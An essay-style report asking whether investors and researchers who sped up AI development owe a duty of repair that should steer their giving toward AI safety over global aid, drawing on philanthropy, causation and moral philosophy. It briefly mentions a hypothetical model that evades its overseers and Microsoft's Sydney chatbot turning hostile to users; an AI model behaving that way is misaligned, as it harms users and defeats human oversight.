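# Do people who helped speed up AI owe repair, and should that change which causes they fund?

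## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Some of the people who most fear that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe also helped build the AI industry. They founded companies, invested in them early, worked in them, or did research that improved their systems, and several have become rich as a result. If their fears are well founded, they seem to have helped put other people in danger, and people who put others in danger usually owe them something. On one view, they should pay to make AI safer before they give to causes unrelated to what they did.

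In an invented case, Ruth put $200,000 into a young AI company in 2021. She already believed that advanced AI might kill a great many people, but thought this company would be more careful than its rivals. Her shares are now worth $50 million, and she plans to give away $10 million this year. She has narrowed the choice to a research group that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control and a charity that hands out bednets to prevent malaria. Her brother Daniel also has $10 million to give, from a chain of garden centres. He agrees with her on every point of fact and value, including how likely AI is to go wrong. Should Ruth give more weight to the AI group than Daniel does? If so, the reason must be what she did, because nothing else separates them.

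Ruth's company is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. AI acceleration means making powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, or intensifying the race to build it. A past contributor is anyone who helped found, fund or staff a frontier developer, or whose research sped up its work. AI safety covers research, policy work and advocacy meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes catastrophe. Global aid is giving that helps people in poor countries now, such as the bednets. A duty of repair, which philosophers also call a remedial duty, is a duty to put right, reduce or make up for harm or danger that one helped cause.

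### How impartial donors rank causes

Most donors choose a cause for personal reasons, such as a death from cancer in the family or a teacher they remember, without comparing it with other causes. *Strategic Cause Selection*, in which the large American funder Coefficient Giving explains its method, treats the choice of cause as the most important one a philanthropist makes. It gives an example of how poorly funding can match need. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about a hundred times the research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death.

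The alternative is a cause ranking: an ordering of problems by how strong a donor's reasons are to spend the next dollar or hour on each. For an impartial donor the measure is the good that the next dollar does. Since nobody can observe that directly, donors estimate it from three factors, which *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* defines so that they multiply together:

good per extra dollar = (good gained ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

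The factors are usually called importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose, for example, that solving one percent of a problem is worth 200 units of good, that raising the field's budget by one percent solves a tenth of a percent of the problem, and that an extra million dollars raises the budget by two percent. The million then buys 200 × 0.1 × 2, or 40 units. In a field with ten times the budget and everything else the same, a million dollars raises the budget by only 0.2 percent and buys 4 units.

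Returns fall as a cause receives more money, so a ranking of causes holds only for the next dollar. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applied this principle. The funder converted premature death, illness and material deprivation into a single unit where it could, and moved money between areas until an additional dollar did about as much good in each.

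Nothing in the formula refers to the donor. If a million dollars of bednets does 40 units of good, it does 40 whether the cheque comes from Ruth or from Daniel. An impartial ranking is therefore normally the same for everyone. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, made this a principle. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, call it cause neutrality, which means choosing among causes by how much good one can do in each, not by personal connections. They allow people to differ in what they work on, since skills and experience differ. That exception matters a great deal for careers but little for money. Ruth may have contacts in AI that help her spot good grants, and if so an impartial ranking can take account of that, but this advantage doesn't mean she owes anything. Daniel could get the same help by hiring her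 as an adviser.

Two donors will rank causes the same way only if they agree on facts and values, and many donors do not agree on these when comparing AI safety with global aid. They disagree partly about whether people who do not yet exist should count. Pummer and MacAskill mention an estimate that the Earth could hold around 10<sup>16</sup> people over the next billion years. If all of those lives count in full, even a very small cut in the chance of human extinction can look better than almost certainly saving a thousand people today. Pummer and MacAskill treat this as a question on which people can reasonably disagree. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on a different worldview, so even a funder committed to comparing causes does not rank them all on one list. In the case of Ruth and Daniel, both hold the same views, so these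 disagreements do not arise.

### Reasons for anyone and reasons for one person

A storm has broken a stranger's window, rain is coming in, and you are passing with a board and some nails. You have a reason to help, and so does anyone else who passes with a board. If you had broken the window yourself by kicking a ball through it, you would have that same reason and a further one that the other passers-by lack.

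The reason that everyone shares is agent-neutral, and the one that holds for you because of what you did is agent-relative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, the philosopher Thomas Nagel found a formal mark of the difference. Write the reason as a rule about any person *p* and any act *A*, and see whether *p* appears in the condition:

- If *A* will keep the rain out of someone's house, then *p* has reason to do *A*.
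- If *A* will mend a window that *p* broke, then *p* has reason to do *A*.

The encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with a phone call. If my reason to call a friend is that it would make someone happy, I could equally well call a stranger who would enjoy it as much, but not if my reason is that it would make *my friend* happy. Philip Pettit's quicker test is whether one can state the reason in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. The reason to keep a promise fails this test (I should do it because *I* promised), and so does the reason in the case of the window in the next street. Philosophers disagree about the best way to draw the distinction, and some doubt that reasons come in general rules, but both versions classify the windows the same way.

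An agent-relative reason applies to anyone in the same position, whatever their tastes or feelings. Anyone who breaks a window has a reason to mend it, and Daniel would have Ruth's reason if he had made her investment. But these reasons are not always strong. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, but will get muddy clothes and be late for work. If you pass that pond on your way to mend the window, you should stop to save the child, even though you broke the window and had no part in the child's fall. So showing that a duty belongs to a particular person doesn't establish its strictness, which is how much the duty can require her to give up and how much other good it can outweigh.

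### The argument

With these terms the claim about Ruth, and about real people in something like her position, becomes an argument in six steps.

1. Past contributors contributed to AI acceleration.
2. That acceleration raised a serious risk to other people.
3. Contributing to a risk of this kind grounds a duty of repair.
4. Funding AI safety discharges the duty, at least in part.
5. The duty is agent-relative, and it is stricter than the duty to aid people whom one has not endangered.
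6. So past contributors should rank AI safety higher, relative to global aid, than other people should.

"What counts as having contributed to AI acceleration" covers premise 1. The report assumes premise 2 throughout for the sake of argument. "What makes a contributor owe repair" covers premise 3 for individuals, and "Whether a community can owe repair" covers it for groups. "Whether reducing a risk can repair having raised it" covers premise 4, and "What forms repair can take, and what contributors have done" returns to it with the record of what people have given and done. "Why repair might bind more strictly than aid" covers premise 5, and "How the duty would change a donor's ranking" covers the step to the conclusion.

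No published work appears to argue the whole chain. The steps come from different writers, most of whom would not go on to the conclusion. Premise 1 has the most support in print. A critic in Salon (2024) claimed that the "AI doomers" who warn of extinction have done more than anyone else to speed up the race to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in all areas. That article is a polemic, but some insiders now make similar claims. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes in *What just happened?* that researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, played a "major role" in advancing what AI can do. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, makes much the same charge against effective altruists, but concedes that perhaps all of it would have happened anyway. This is a large concession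 because acceleration, as defined above, depends on what would otherwise have happened. A list of who held which job therefore cannot establish premise 1 by itself.

None of these writers concludes that anyone has a duty to pay. Ngo wants accountability, by which he means honest public conversations about what went wrong, and he wants people to let the quality of those conversations guide whom they work for and fund. henryaj does not infer a duty of any kind. In online forums, people close to the field have suggested pledges under which AI company staff would give part of their pay to AI safety to offset their work, but they have offered little argument for premises 3 and 5.

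Those premises have to come from moral philosophy, above all from the debate on whether people who emit carbon can make up for it by paying to cut emissions elsewhere. Philosophers have also argued that some giving is really repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) finds this idea in Kant, who doubted that a rich man's help to the needy counts as beneficence when an unjust government made him rich and them poor. Chiara Cordelli develops the idea further, arguing that whatever donors own beyond what they would have under just institutions is not morally theirs, and that they have no discretion over it. In her view, reparative justice requires them to spend it on improving the lives of those in their society who have least.

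Cordelli's view shows that a donation can be a debt rather than an act of generosity, and that the debt can determine where the money goes. But on her view the money goes to the worst off, which does not obviously mean AI researchers. If Ruth's $50 million came partly from unjust institutions, she may owe repair for that too, and Daniel may owe it for the money he made from his garden centres. The argument about AI therefore has to rest on the danger Ruth helped to create, not on her wealth. An investor who lost everything when their company failed might have contributed just as much to the race, and would owe repair on the same ground, with much less money to pay it.

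### How much depends on the risk

Informed people disagree about premise 2 more widely than about almost any comparable question. In 2026, some who have studied the matter for years put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone well above one half. Others who are worried assume a chance of about one in ten, and some researchers and investors think the danger is too remote to act on. There is no agreed method for estimating these chances. Concern is also common inside AI companies. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. Other people think delay is the danger. Salon quotes the view that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI would have prevented deaths.

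Premise 2 concerns the risk that acceleration added, so a high estimate of the total risk does not settle it. Ngo, for example, accepts premise 1 but says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. A reader commenting on the earlier *What just happened?* post points out that many people think it is good that Anthropic exists, because it has done more alignment work than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, and it may support a pause. If that is right, Ruth's investment could have lowered the risk even though it sped up the technology, in which case she would have nothing to repair.

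It matters how much someone raised the risk, as well as whether they raised it. About eight billion people are alive. Raising the chance that all of them die by one in a hundred thousand amounts, on average, to 80,000 deaths, and it is easy to believe that someone who did that owes a great deal. Raising it by one in a billion amounts to eight deaths. Ruth was one investor among many, and her own share might be smaller still. As the added risk shrinks, premise 3 has less harm to apply to, and premise 5 becomes harder to believe, because a duty to make up for a tiny risk would have to outweigh the lives of children whom bednets would almost certainly save.

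## What counts as having contributed to AI acceleration

Ruth's responsibility for the added risk, like any real investor's, depends on what her money or work changed. The public record has good information on who paid and reasonably good information on who built what, but much less on what would have happened without them.

### Who paid, who built and who published

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who became rich as a co-founder of Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reported in 2023 that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He says his fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, though people often describe him as one of the company's first backers. By his account, the fund took part in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind, which Google bought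 in 2014.

Tallinn's role at Anthropic was larger. In 2021 he led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. The lead investor in a round settles the terms with the company and usually puts in a large share. Other investors supplied the rest, and Anthropic listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among them.

Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, invested much more. He led the $580 million second round about a year later, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn as an investor. FTX supplied $500 million (86 percent) in return for non-voting shares. This limited Bankman-Fried's power to steer the company, but his money could still buy just as much computing power.

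Moskovitz is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed unrestricted support instead. *OpenAI general support* (2017) justifies the grant mainly by the partnership and much less by the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and share oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

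Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that later led to ChatGPT. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as it could but delay releasing them, so that it would have a lead and time to make them safe. In 2021 he and Daniela left to found Anthropic, and at least nine other OpenAI employees went with them (*Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, AI Business, 2021).

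Christiano's main contribution was a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People say which of two outputs from an AI system they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Christiano, Amodei and others published the method in 2017, using it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT. Christiano says he worked on it because most of the more ambitious ideas for controlling AI use the same ingredients, and nobody could test those ideas properly until the basic version worked.

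He has also estimated how much harm this did, which few contributors have done. He makes a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days.

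Investors and engineers can both contribute to AI acceleration, though an investor enables other people to build a system while an engineer builds it. Many philosophers think that enabling harm is less serious than doing it.

### Three tests of contribution

Under the familiar "but for" test, an act contributed to an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Whether Tallinn's 2021 investment in Anthropic passes depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is that Anthropic exists, the investment may well fail the test, because others might have provided the money. If it is that Anthropic had this money from these investors in the spring of 2021, the investment trivially passes. The outcome that matters here is acceleration, and the investment passes if its absence would have delayed Anthropic by even a month and that delay would have slowed the industry as a whole.

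Lawyers and philosophers have long known that the but-for test fails when an outcome has several causes, each of which would have been enough. Many of them prefer to ask whether an act was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome (the "NESS" test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). One such set for Anthropic's early work consists of the founders, their staff, rented computers and just enough money to pay for it all, including Tallinn's. Without his money the set is no longer sufficient, so he contributed. Venture capitalists might have replaced his money, but the set doesn't include money they never provided. The test counts a great many people as contributors, and the landlord of Anthropic's early office in San Francisco seems to be one of them.

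A third test is whether the act made the outcome more likely. It suits research and early investment, whose results nobody can foresee, and it measures how much someone contributed as well as whether they did. If Anthropic had a 95 percent chance of raising the same sum without Tallinn and was certain to raise it with him, he increased the probability by five percentage points. For the landlord, the figure would be close to zero.

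How much a grant contributed can depend heavily on how much other money was available. A critic of the OpenAI grant compared research at the company to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a one percent chance of producing a breakthrough. The $30 million grant buys thirty draws. If OpenAI has $100 million from elsewhere, its chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent. The grant raises that to 73 percent, which is a large contribution. If OpenAI has $1 billion from elsewhere, a breakthrough is already almost certain, and the grant raises the chance by about 1 in 90,000.

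Moskovitz thinks this is a bad analogy. He sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did only research for most of its life, and saw it raise money several times because an investor liked the story and the smaller results along the way. He thinks OpenAI could have survived without a breakthrough if it found another $30 million when its money ran low, and its original backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion. Without the grant, he thinks, OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors sooner and set up its for-profit arm earlier. He puts the chance that it would never have started at "effectively 0%". He hopes the grant slowed acceleration, but claims only to be sceptical that it added any.

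### Whether someone else would have paid

Moskovitz's defence rests on replaceability, the claim that someone else would have done the same thing if the contributor hadn't. Tallinn makes the argument most directly. He says well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps on better terms for the company. He suspects the founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He has tried to imagine a world in which he declined to invest, and does not find it obviously better.

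Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies who helped run a training programme for safety researchers, disagreed with Tallinn in 2025. He argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time getting started without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that it might have lost much of its base if the people worried about AI had also refused as a group to support another company in the race. After Tallinn replied, Ellen accepted that venture capitalists were probably interested enough at the time for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars anyway. He still objected that an investment from someone known to fear AI looks like an endorsement and makes it harder for the investor to criticise the company later.

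This is the better objection, because an endorsement from people known to worry about safety is much harder to replace than money. Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) made a similar point about the OpenAI grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it was getting something else, most obviously the approval of the best-known funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of that funder's other AI safety grants combined. Tallinn concedes that Anthropic may have found it easier to recruit its first staff because it could point to investors who shared its concerns, but says it's unclear whether it did.

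He also accepts one criticism of his reasoning as fair. If everyone who fears AI decides that their own money changes nothing, they will all invest, so perhaps each of them should ask which policy would be best for people in their position to follow. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to work. He declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, become biased in its favour, or personally take part in something he thought raised the risk. A policy of staying out would not have kept out ordinary venture capitalists, and its main effect would have been on the company's reputation and hiring.

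It is also harder to assume that other investors would have replaced FTX's money. Ellen's concession concerned a few hundred million dollars, whereas FTX alone invested $500 million, before ChatGPT came out. Google later invested $300 million and Amazon eventually $8 billion, but the market had changed by then, so their investments are weak evidence of what anyone would have paid in 2022.

Even if Tallinn is right that every dollar he invested would have come from someone else, it doesn't follow that he contributed nothing. Suppose two people, unaware of each other, each put a lethal dose of poison in a man's coffee, and he drinks it and dies. The but-for test wrongly clears both of them, because the other dose would have killed him anyway. Under the NESS test, more sensibly, both contributed to his death, because each dose was a necessary part of a set of conditions, that dose and his drinking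 the coffee, that was enough to kill him.

Tallinn's case is slightly different, because the venture capitalists never paid. It resembles a case in which one person pours the poison while another stands by with a second bottle, ready to pour if the first loses his nerve. The person standing by may be wicked, but his readiness does nothing to undo what the poisoner did. In the same way, the existence of willing venture capitalists does not turn Tallinn into someone who never invested. (Nothing in the comparison implies that he meant harm. Questions of fault belong to "What makes a contributor owe repair".)

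The definition of acceleration compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, which can mean a world without Tallinn's money or a world without anyone's. If nobody had been willing to fund Anthropic, the race would have had one fewer serious competitor. Its funders as a group brought that competitor into existence, and each of them contributed to this, even if the group could have spared any one of them. If Tallinn alone had stayed out, the race might have looked almost the same. Replaceability therefore reduces the difference a person made, perhaps nearly to nothing, without removing the contribution.

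AI also differs from poison because a second lethal dose adds nothing to the first, while AI can usually absorb more money. If Tallinn's investment kept a venture capitalist out of Anthropic, the venture capitalist still had that money to invest elsewhere. If it went to another AI company, total spending on AI rose by roughly the amount Tallinn invested, even though Anthropic received no more than it would have anyway. If it went into restaurants, the total did not change. The effect of his investment on the industry therefore depends only partly on where Anthropic would otherwise have raised the money.

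### Whether the contribution raised or lowered the risk

Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in Anthropic to "displace money that doesn't care". This plan makes sense only if other investors would have put in the money without him. But in that case, his investment did little to speed Anthropic up, and it mainly affected who owned the company and whom its leaders listened to. That effect could have made the world safer. At the time, he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he also called its founding "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

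A simple sum separates the two effects:

change in risk = (months sooner × risk added by each month lost) − risk removed by having more careful people in front

Suppose a company brings powerful AI forward by two months, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 0.2 points. If having the company among the leaders removes 0.3 points, the company lowers the risk by 0.1 points overall, but if it removes only 0.1 points, the company raises the risk by the same amount. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and small changes in them reverse the result. Richard Ngo's doubt about whether speeding AI up has been bad for the world concerns the risk added by lost preparation, which is the 0.2 points in this example.

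Christiano argues that the first half is small. If researchers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, a developer that later pushes ahead can do so very suddenly, with much more hardware than anyone has experience using safely. He thinks steadier progress now avoids some of that jump, and that most of the useful safety work will happen once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. In his view, these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower. Ellen replies that using more chips creates more demand, so manufacturers build more of them and the store of unused hardware does not run down as planned. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size is an empirical question about the chip industry that neither has tried to answer in detail.

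The net effect also depends on what careful people do when they are in the lead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, thinks that AI companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's whole future at more than one in ten, and thinks that Anthropic might cause the disaster or play an important part in it. These views are consistent, because a company can lower the total risk and still be a possible source of the catastrophe.

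Carlsmith adds that an employee's effect can differ from the employer's. A safety researcher might lower the risk while working for a company that raises it. This defence is weaker for investors, because they seldom decide whether a company spends their money on safety research or on training a larger model.

Defenders of the safety-minded staff also argue that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, it will be built by people who don't worry, and the delay gained may be short. But Ellen thinks no safety work done at Anthropic or before it was good enough to make up for the speed-up that Anthropic's founders caused, first at OpenAI and then by competing with it.

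### What would settle it, and what people have offered

If Anthropic had competing investment offers in 2021, records of them would show how replaceable its investors were. Early employees could say whether they would have joined a company with ordinary backers. Minutes of meetings where a cautious director, investor or researcher changed a decision would help show whether such people's involvement had a positive or negative effect overall.

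Most of the evidence people have offered is recollection, often from those with the greatest interest in the answer. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda at OpenAI and encouraged its leaders to spend time on them. He adds that a single board member's influence is hard to demonstrate, and that he isn't sure what he can legally share. His account may be true, but people who weren't involved can't check it.

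The most careful exchange about the size of the speed-up concerned ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off the wider commercial race. Oliver Habryka, who helps run an online forum where people discuss AI risk, estimated that ChatGPT drew an extra $10 billion into AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he could accept it once it was clear that Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023. Habryka put that total at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. He still expected a bigger effect on when powerful AI would arrive, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at general AI than most AI spending, and because Google and Microsoft were now competing.

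| Who made the estimate | What they were judging | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Ellen | The existence of OpenAI | At least a few years |

Ellen's figure is for the arrival of a product like ChatGPT, while the others are for the arrival of powerful AI, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Ellen bases his figure partly on Hao's reporting that Google did not fully commit to large language models until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. This is some evidence that OpenAI as a whole was not replaceable, but much weaker evidence that any one of its several funders was irreplaceable.

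Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that OpenAI could have got similar results by training its model on examples of good conversations, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and better than people expected language models to be. Then in early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became hostile to some of its users. Habryka thought Sydney showed what companies would have sold without RLHF, and concluded that the technique had mattered a great deal commercially. His comparison relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the system. Another participant in the discussion attributed Sydney's behaviour to poor training by Microsoft, since other models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

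The evidence on whether a contribution sped AI up or slowed it down has mostly concerned Anthropic. Part of the early case for backing the company was that it would study powerful models without pushing the leading edge forward. In 2022 it trained its first Claude model and held it back from release. Moskovitz reportedly believed that staying behind the leading edge was company policy, and the writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei that October. Some employees have since said this was a priority at the time, not a commitment. By April 2023 Anthropic was telling potential investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. An investor who relied on the earlier understanding may have funded more acceleration than he expected. In 2025 Ellen compiled a long case against the company. An employee who had joined in 2021 replied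 that he thought many of the factual claims in it were wrong, partly because of information that is not public, but that he had no time or energy to respond in detail.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn praised Anthropic for limiting the release of a very capable model called Mythos, and suggested that one company's restraint could ease some of the pressure on the others. People who argue for having careful developers in front expect this kind of benefit. But Tallinn also said that he had no direct part in the decision, and that individual investors have less and less influence as the company grows. If so, his money may have helped create a more careful company without giving him much say in how careful it would be.

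Anthropic also amended its core safety principle that year as competition grew. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She has always thought it worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the harm its products can do now, so she would not have given it much credit for carefulness anyway. The change matters more for people who did, because a company that loosens its rules when rivals catch up is less of a safeguard than they thought.

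In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had publicly agreed with him. Sceptics suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the products are, which Coxon denied. Because he and his colleagues know the work first-hand, their fears are evidence that it is dangerous. But whether Anthropic's contribution was harmful or beneficial depends on whether the danger would be smaller if the company had never existed, and people who fully agree about the danger still disagree about that.

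A small investor like Ruth has a modest share even on generous estimates of the speed-up. Suppose her $200,000 made up 0.16 percent of a funding round the size of Anthropic's first. If the whole round brought powerful AI forward by a week, her proportional share is about sixteen minutes. If other investors would have supplied nine-tenths of her money without her, she made a difference of less than two minutes. If the round brought powerful AI forward by a year and nobody would have replaced her, her share is about fourteen hours.

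## What makes a contributor owe repair

Causing a loss does not always create a debt. If a better bakery opens across the street from an old one and takes half its customers, the old baker loses a good deal of money, but the new baker owes him nothing. Even if Ruth's $200,000 brought powerful AI forward by sixteen minutes, and losing those minutes made the world slightly more dangerous, Premise 3 still needs a reason why she owes repair when the new baker does not.

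W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), counts reparation as a basic kind of duty, along with duties such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not injuring others. He thought any of these could give way to another in a particular case. He says reparation rests on "a previous wrongful act", so on his account Ruth owes repair only if it was wrong of her to invest.

The political philosopher David Miller has a longer list. His connection theory starts with people in a condition that nobody should have to endure, and looks for someone with a duty to put it right. He is mainly interested in nations, but most of the theory fits individuals just as well. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, sets out the six connections that can pick someone out:

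- causal responsibility: what they did helped bring the harm about
- moral responsibility: they brought it about in a way that deserves blame
- outcome responsibility: a reasonable person in their place would have foreseen that their act would contribute to it, whether or not they deserve blame
- benefit: they gained from it, even if they played no part in causing it
- capacity: they are able to put it right
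- community: they belong to some community that includes the victims

Miller gives no formula for weighing these six connections. Thom Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller's remark that "there is no algorithm", which leaves only intuitions about how much each connection matters. Dzah takes Miller to mean that all six count equally, but equal weights would also be a formula. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, had already objected that under Miller's theory a state could cause suffering abroad, deserve the blame for it, and still have no duty to relieve it. That might happen if a rich neighbour with close ties to the victims looked like a better candidate.

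Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, proposed a two-stage procedure. Dzah builds on it and would first identify the nations able to help, then weigh their other connections, since it makes no sense to assign a task to someone who can't do it. This is sensible if the aim is to get help to the victims. But it doesn't resolve the original objection, and it now excludes a bankrupt culprit at the first stage.

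Iwaki's *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* distinguishes two kinds of reasoning about responsibility. In remedial reasoning, we start with a problem and look for someone to solve it. In reparatory reasoning, we start with what people did or gained and ask what they owe as a result. The trouble arises largely because Miller's reasoning is remedial, while the argument about Ruth is reparatory, since it concerns whether she has a reason that her brother Daniel lacks. Capacity and community cannot supply that reason, because Ruth and Daniel have the same $10 million to give and live on the same endangered planet. The remaining possible sources are fault, responsibility without fault, and benefit.

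### Fault and good faith

An executive at a frontier developer sees test results showing that a new model evades its overseers. He hides the results from the board and releases the model to beat a rival. He is plainly at fault, and he owes repair for raising the risk from AI if anyone does.

Contributors who feared AI from the start are a much harder case. People who cause harm often plead ignorance, and sometimes the plea is good. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, takes 1985 as roughly the date by which everyone could know that greenhouse gases were likely to cause harmful warming, and thinks nations aren't to blame for what they emitted before then. These contributors can't use that excuse, because they knew about the danger. Their defence is that they acted as they did in order to reduce it.

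It is a strong defence. In 2021, someone who feared AI could back a careful company, or could stay out and leave the race to people who feared it less. Every choice gambled with other people's lives, and many conscientious, well-informed people judged that backing a careful company was safer. If that belief was reasonable, then Ruth did what a decent person in her position had good reason to do. It seems perverse to demand repair from her, when she acted partly for the sake of the people she supposedly owes. The demand would also drive careful investors away and leave the industry to careless ones, who never thought they were endangering anyone and would ignore it.

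The law sometimes reflects this last point. Foresters light controlled fires to burn off dry brush before a wildfire can reach it, and occasionally one escapes and burns down a barn. To encourage landowners to do more of this burning, Florida holds certified burners liable for the damage only if they were grossly negligent.

But good faith excuses only reasonable beliefs, and people are bad at judging whether their own beliefs are reasonable. Ruth's shares are now worth 250 times what she paid. The chance of such a profit gives anyone a motive to find the argument for investing persuasive, which is partly why Wei Dai did not invest in Anthropic. Ruth may have reasoned well, but she should have checked her reasoning more carefully than a person with nothing to gain.

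The excuse can also stop applying. Miller treats emissions after 1985 differently from earlier ones, because once people recognise the need for an agreement to limit some activity, carrying on as before is itself a way of doing harm. Similarly, a person who backed Anthropic in 2021 because she understood that it would stay behind the leading edge may have had a good excuse. She would need a different excuse for investing more in 2023, once the company was pitching investors a plan to overtake its rivals.

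### Owing something after acting rightly

Even if good faith clears Ruth of fault, she might still owe repair. Ross's definition alone would imply that she owes nothing, but he also describes a case where someone owes repair without being at fault. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you stopped to help someone in distress, he thinks you did the right thing and have no cause for shame, but should still make it up to your friend somehow.

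Joel Feinberg gave the best-known example of this kind in 1978. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and survives for three days by eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture. He was right to do it, and nearly everyone agrees that he should pay for what he used. The case is a counterexample to the simplest version of the good-faith objection, which holds that anyone who acted rightly owes nothing.

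The hiker case does not defeat the better version of the argument, because the hiker used up another man's property to save himself. A firefighter who breaks down the cabin door to put out a fire inside doesn't owe the owner a door, because she broke it for his sake. A contributor who acted only to protect the public is more like the firefighter than the hiker. Ruth, who wanted to protect the public and also hoped to make money, is somewhere in between. The firefighter comparison is imperfect, though, because the public employs firefighters and gives them permission to break doors, while nobody asked the people who feared AI to help build it.

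In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Robert Adams (2014) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who tries to save a man from a burning building and accidentally drops him from a twelfth-storey window. The rescuer may have done nothing wrong, but Adams says we expect her to feel terrible about her own part in the death, not just sad as a witness would be. If she didn't feel terrible, we would wonder how much she had cared about succeeding.

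Bernard Williams described this feeling in the 1970s, in his essay *Moral Luck*, and called it agent-regret. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he got over it too easily. He may want to do something for the family to make amends. The example shows that a blameless person who causes harm stands in a different relation to it from everyone else. It doesn't show that he owes the family money, because wanting to make amends is not the same as having a duty to. It also involves a death, whereas Ruth is so far more like a driver whose brakes fail on an empty street. The section "Whether reducing a risk can repair having raised it" discusses whether there is anything to repair in that situation.

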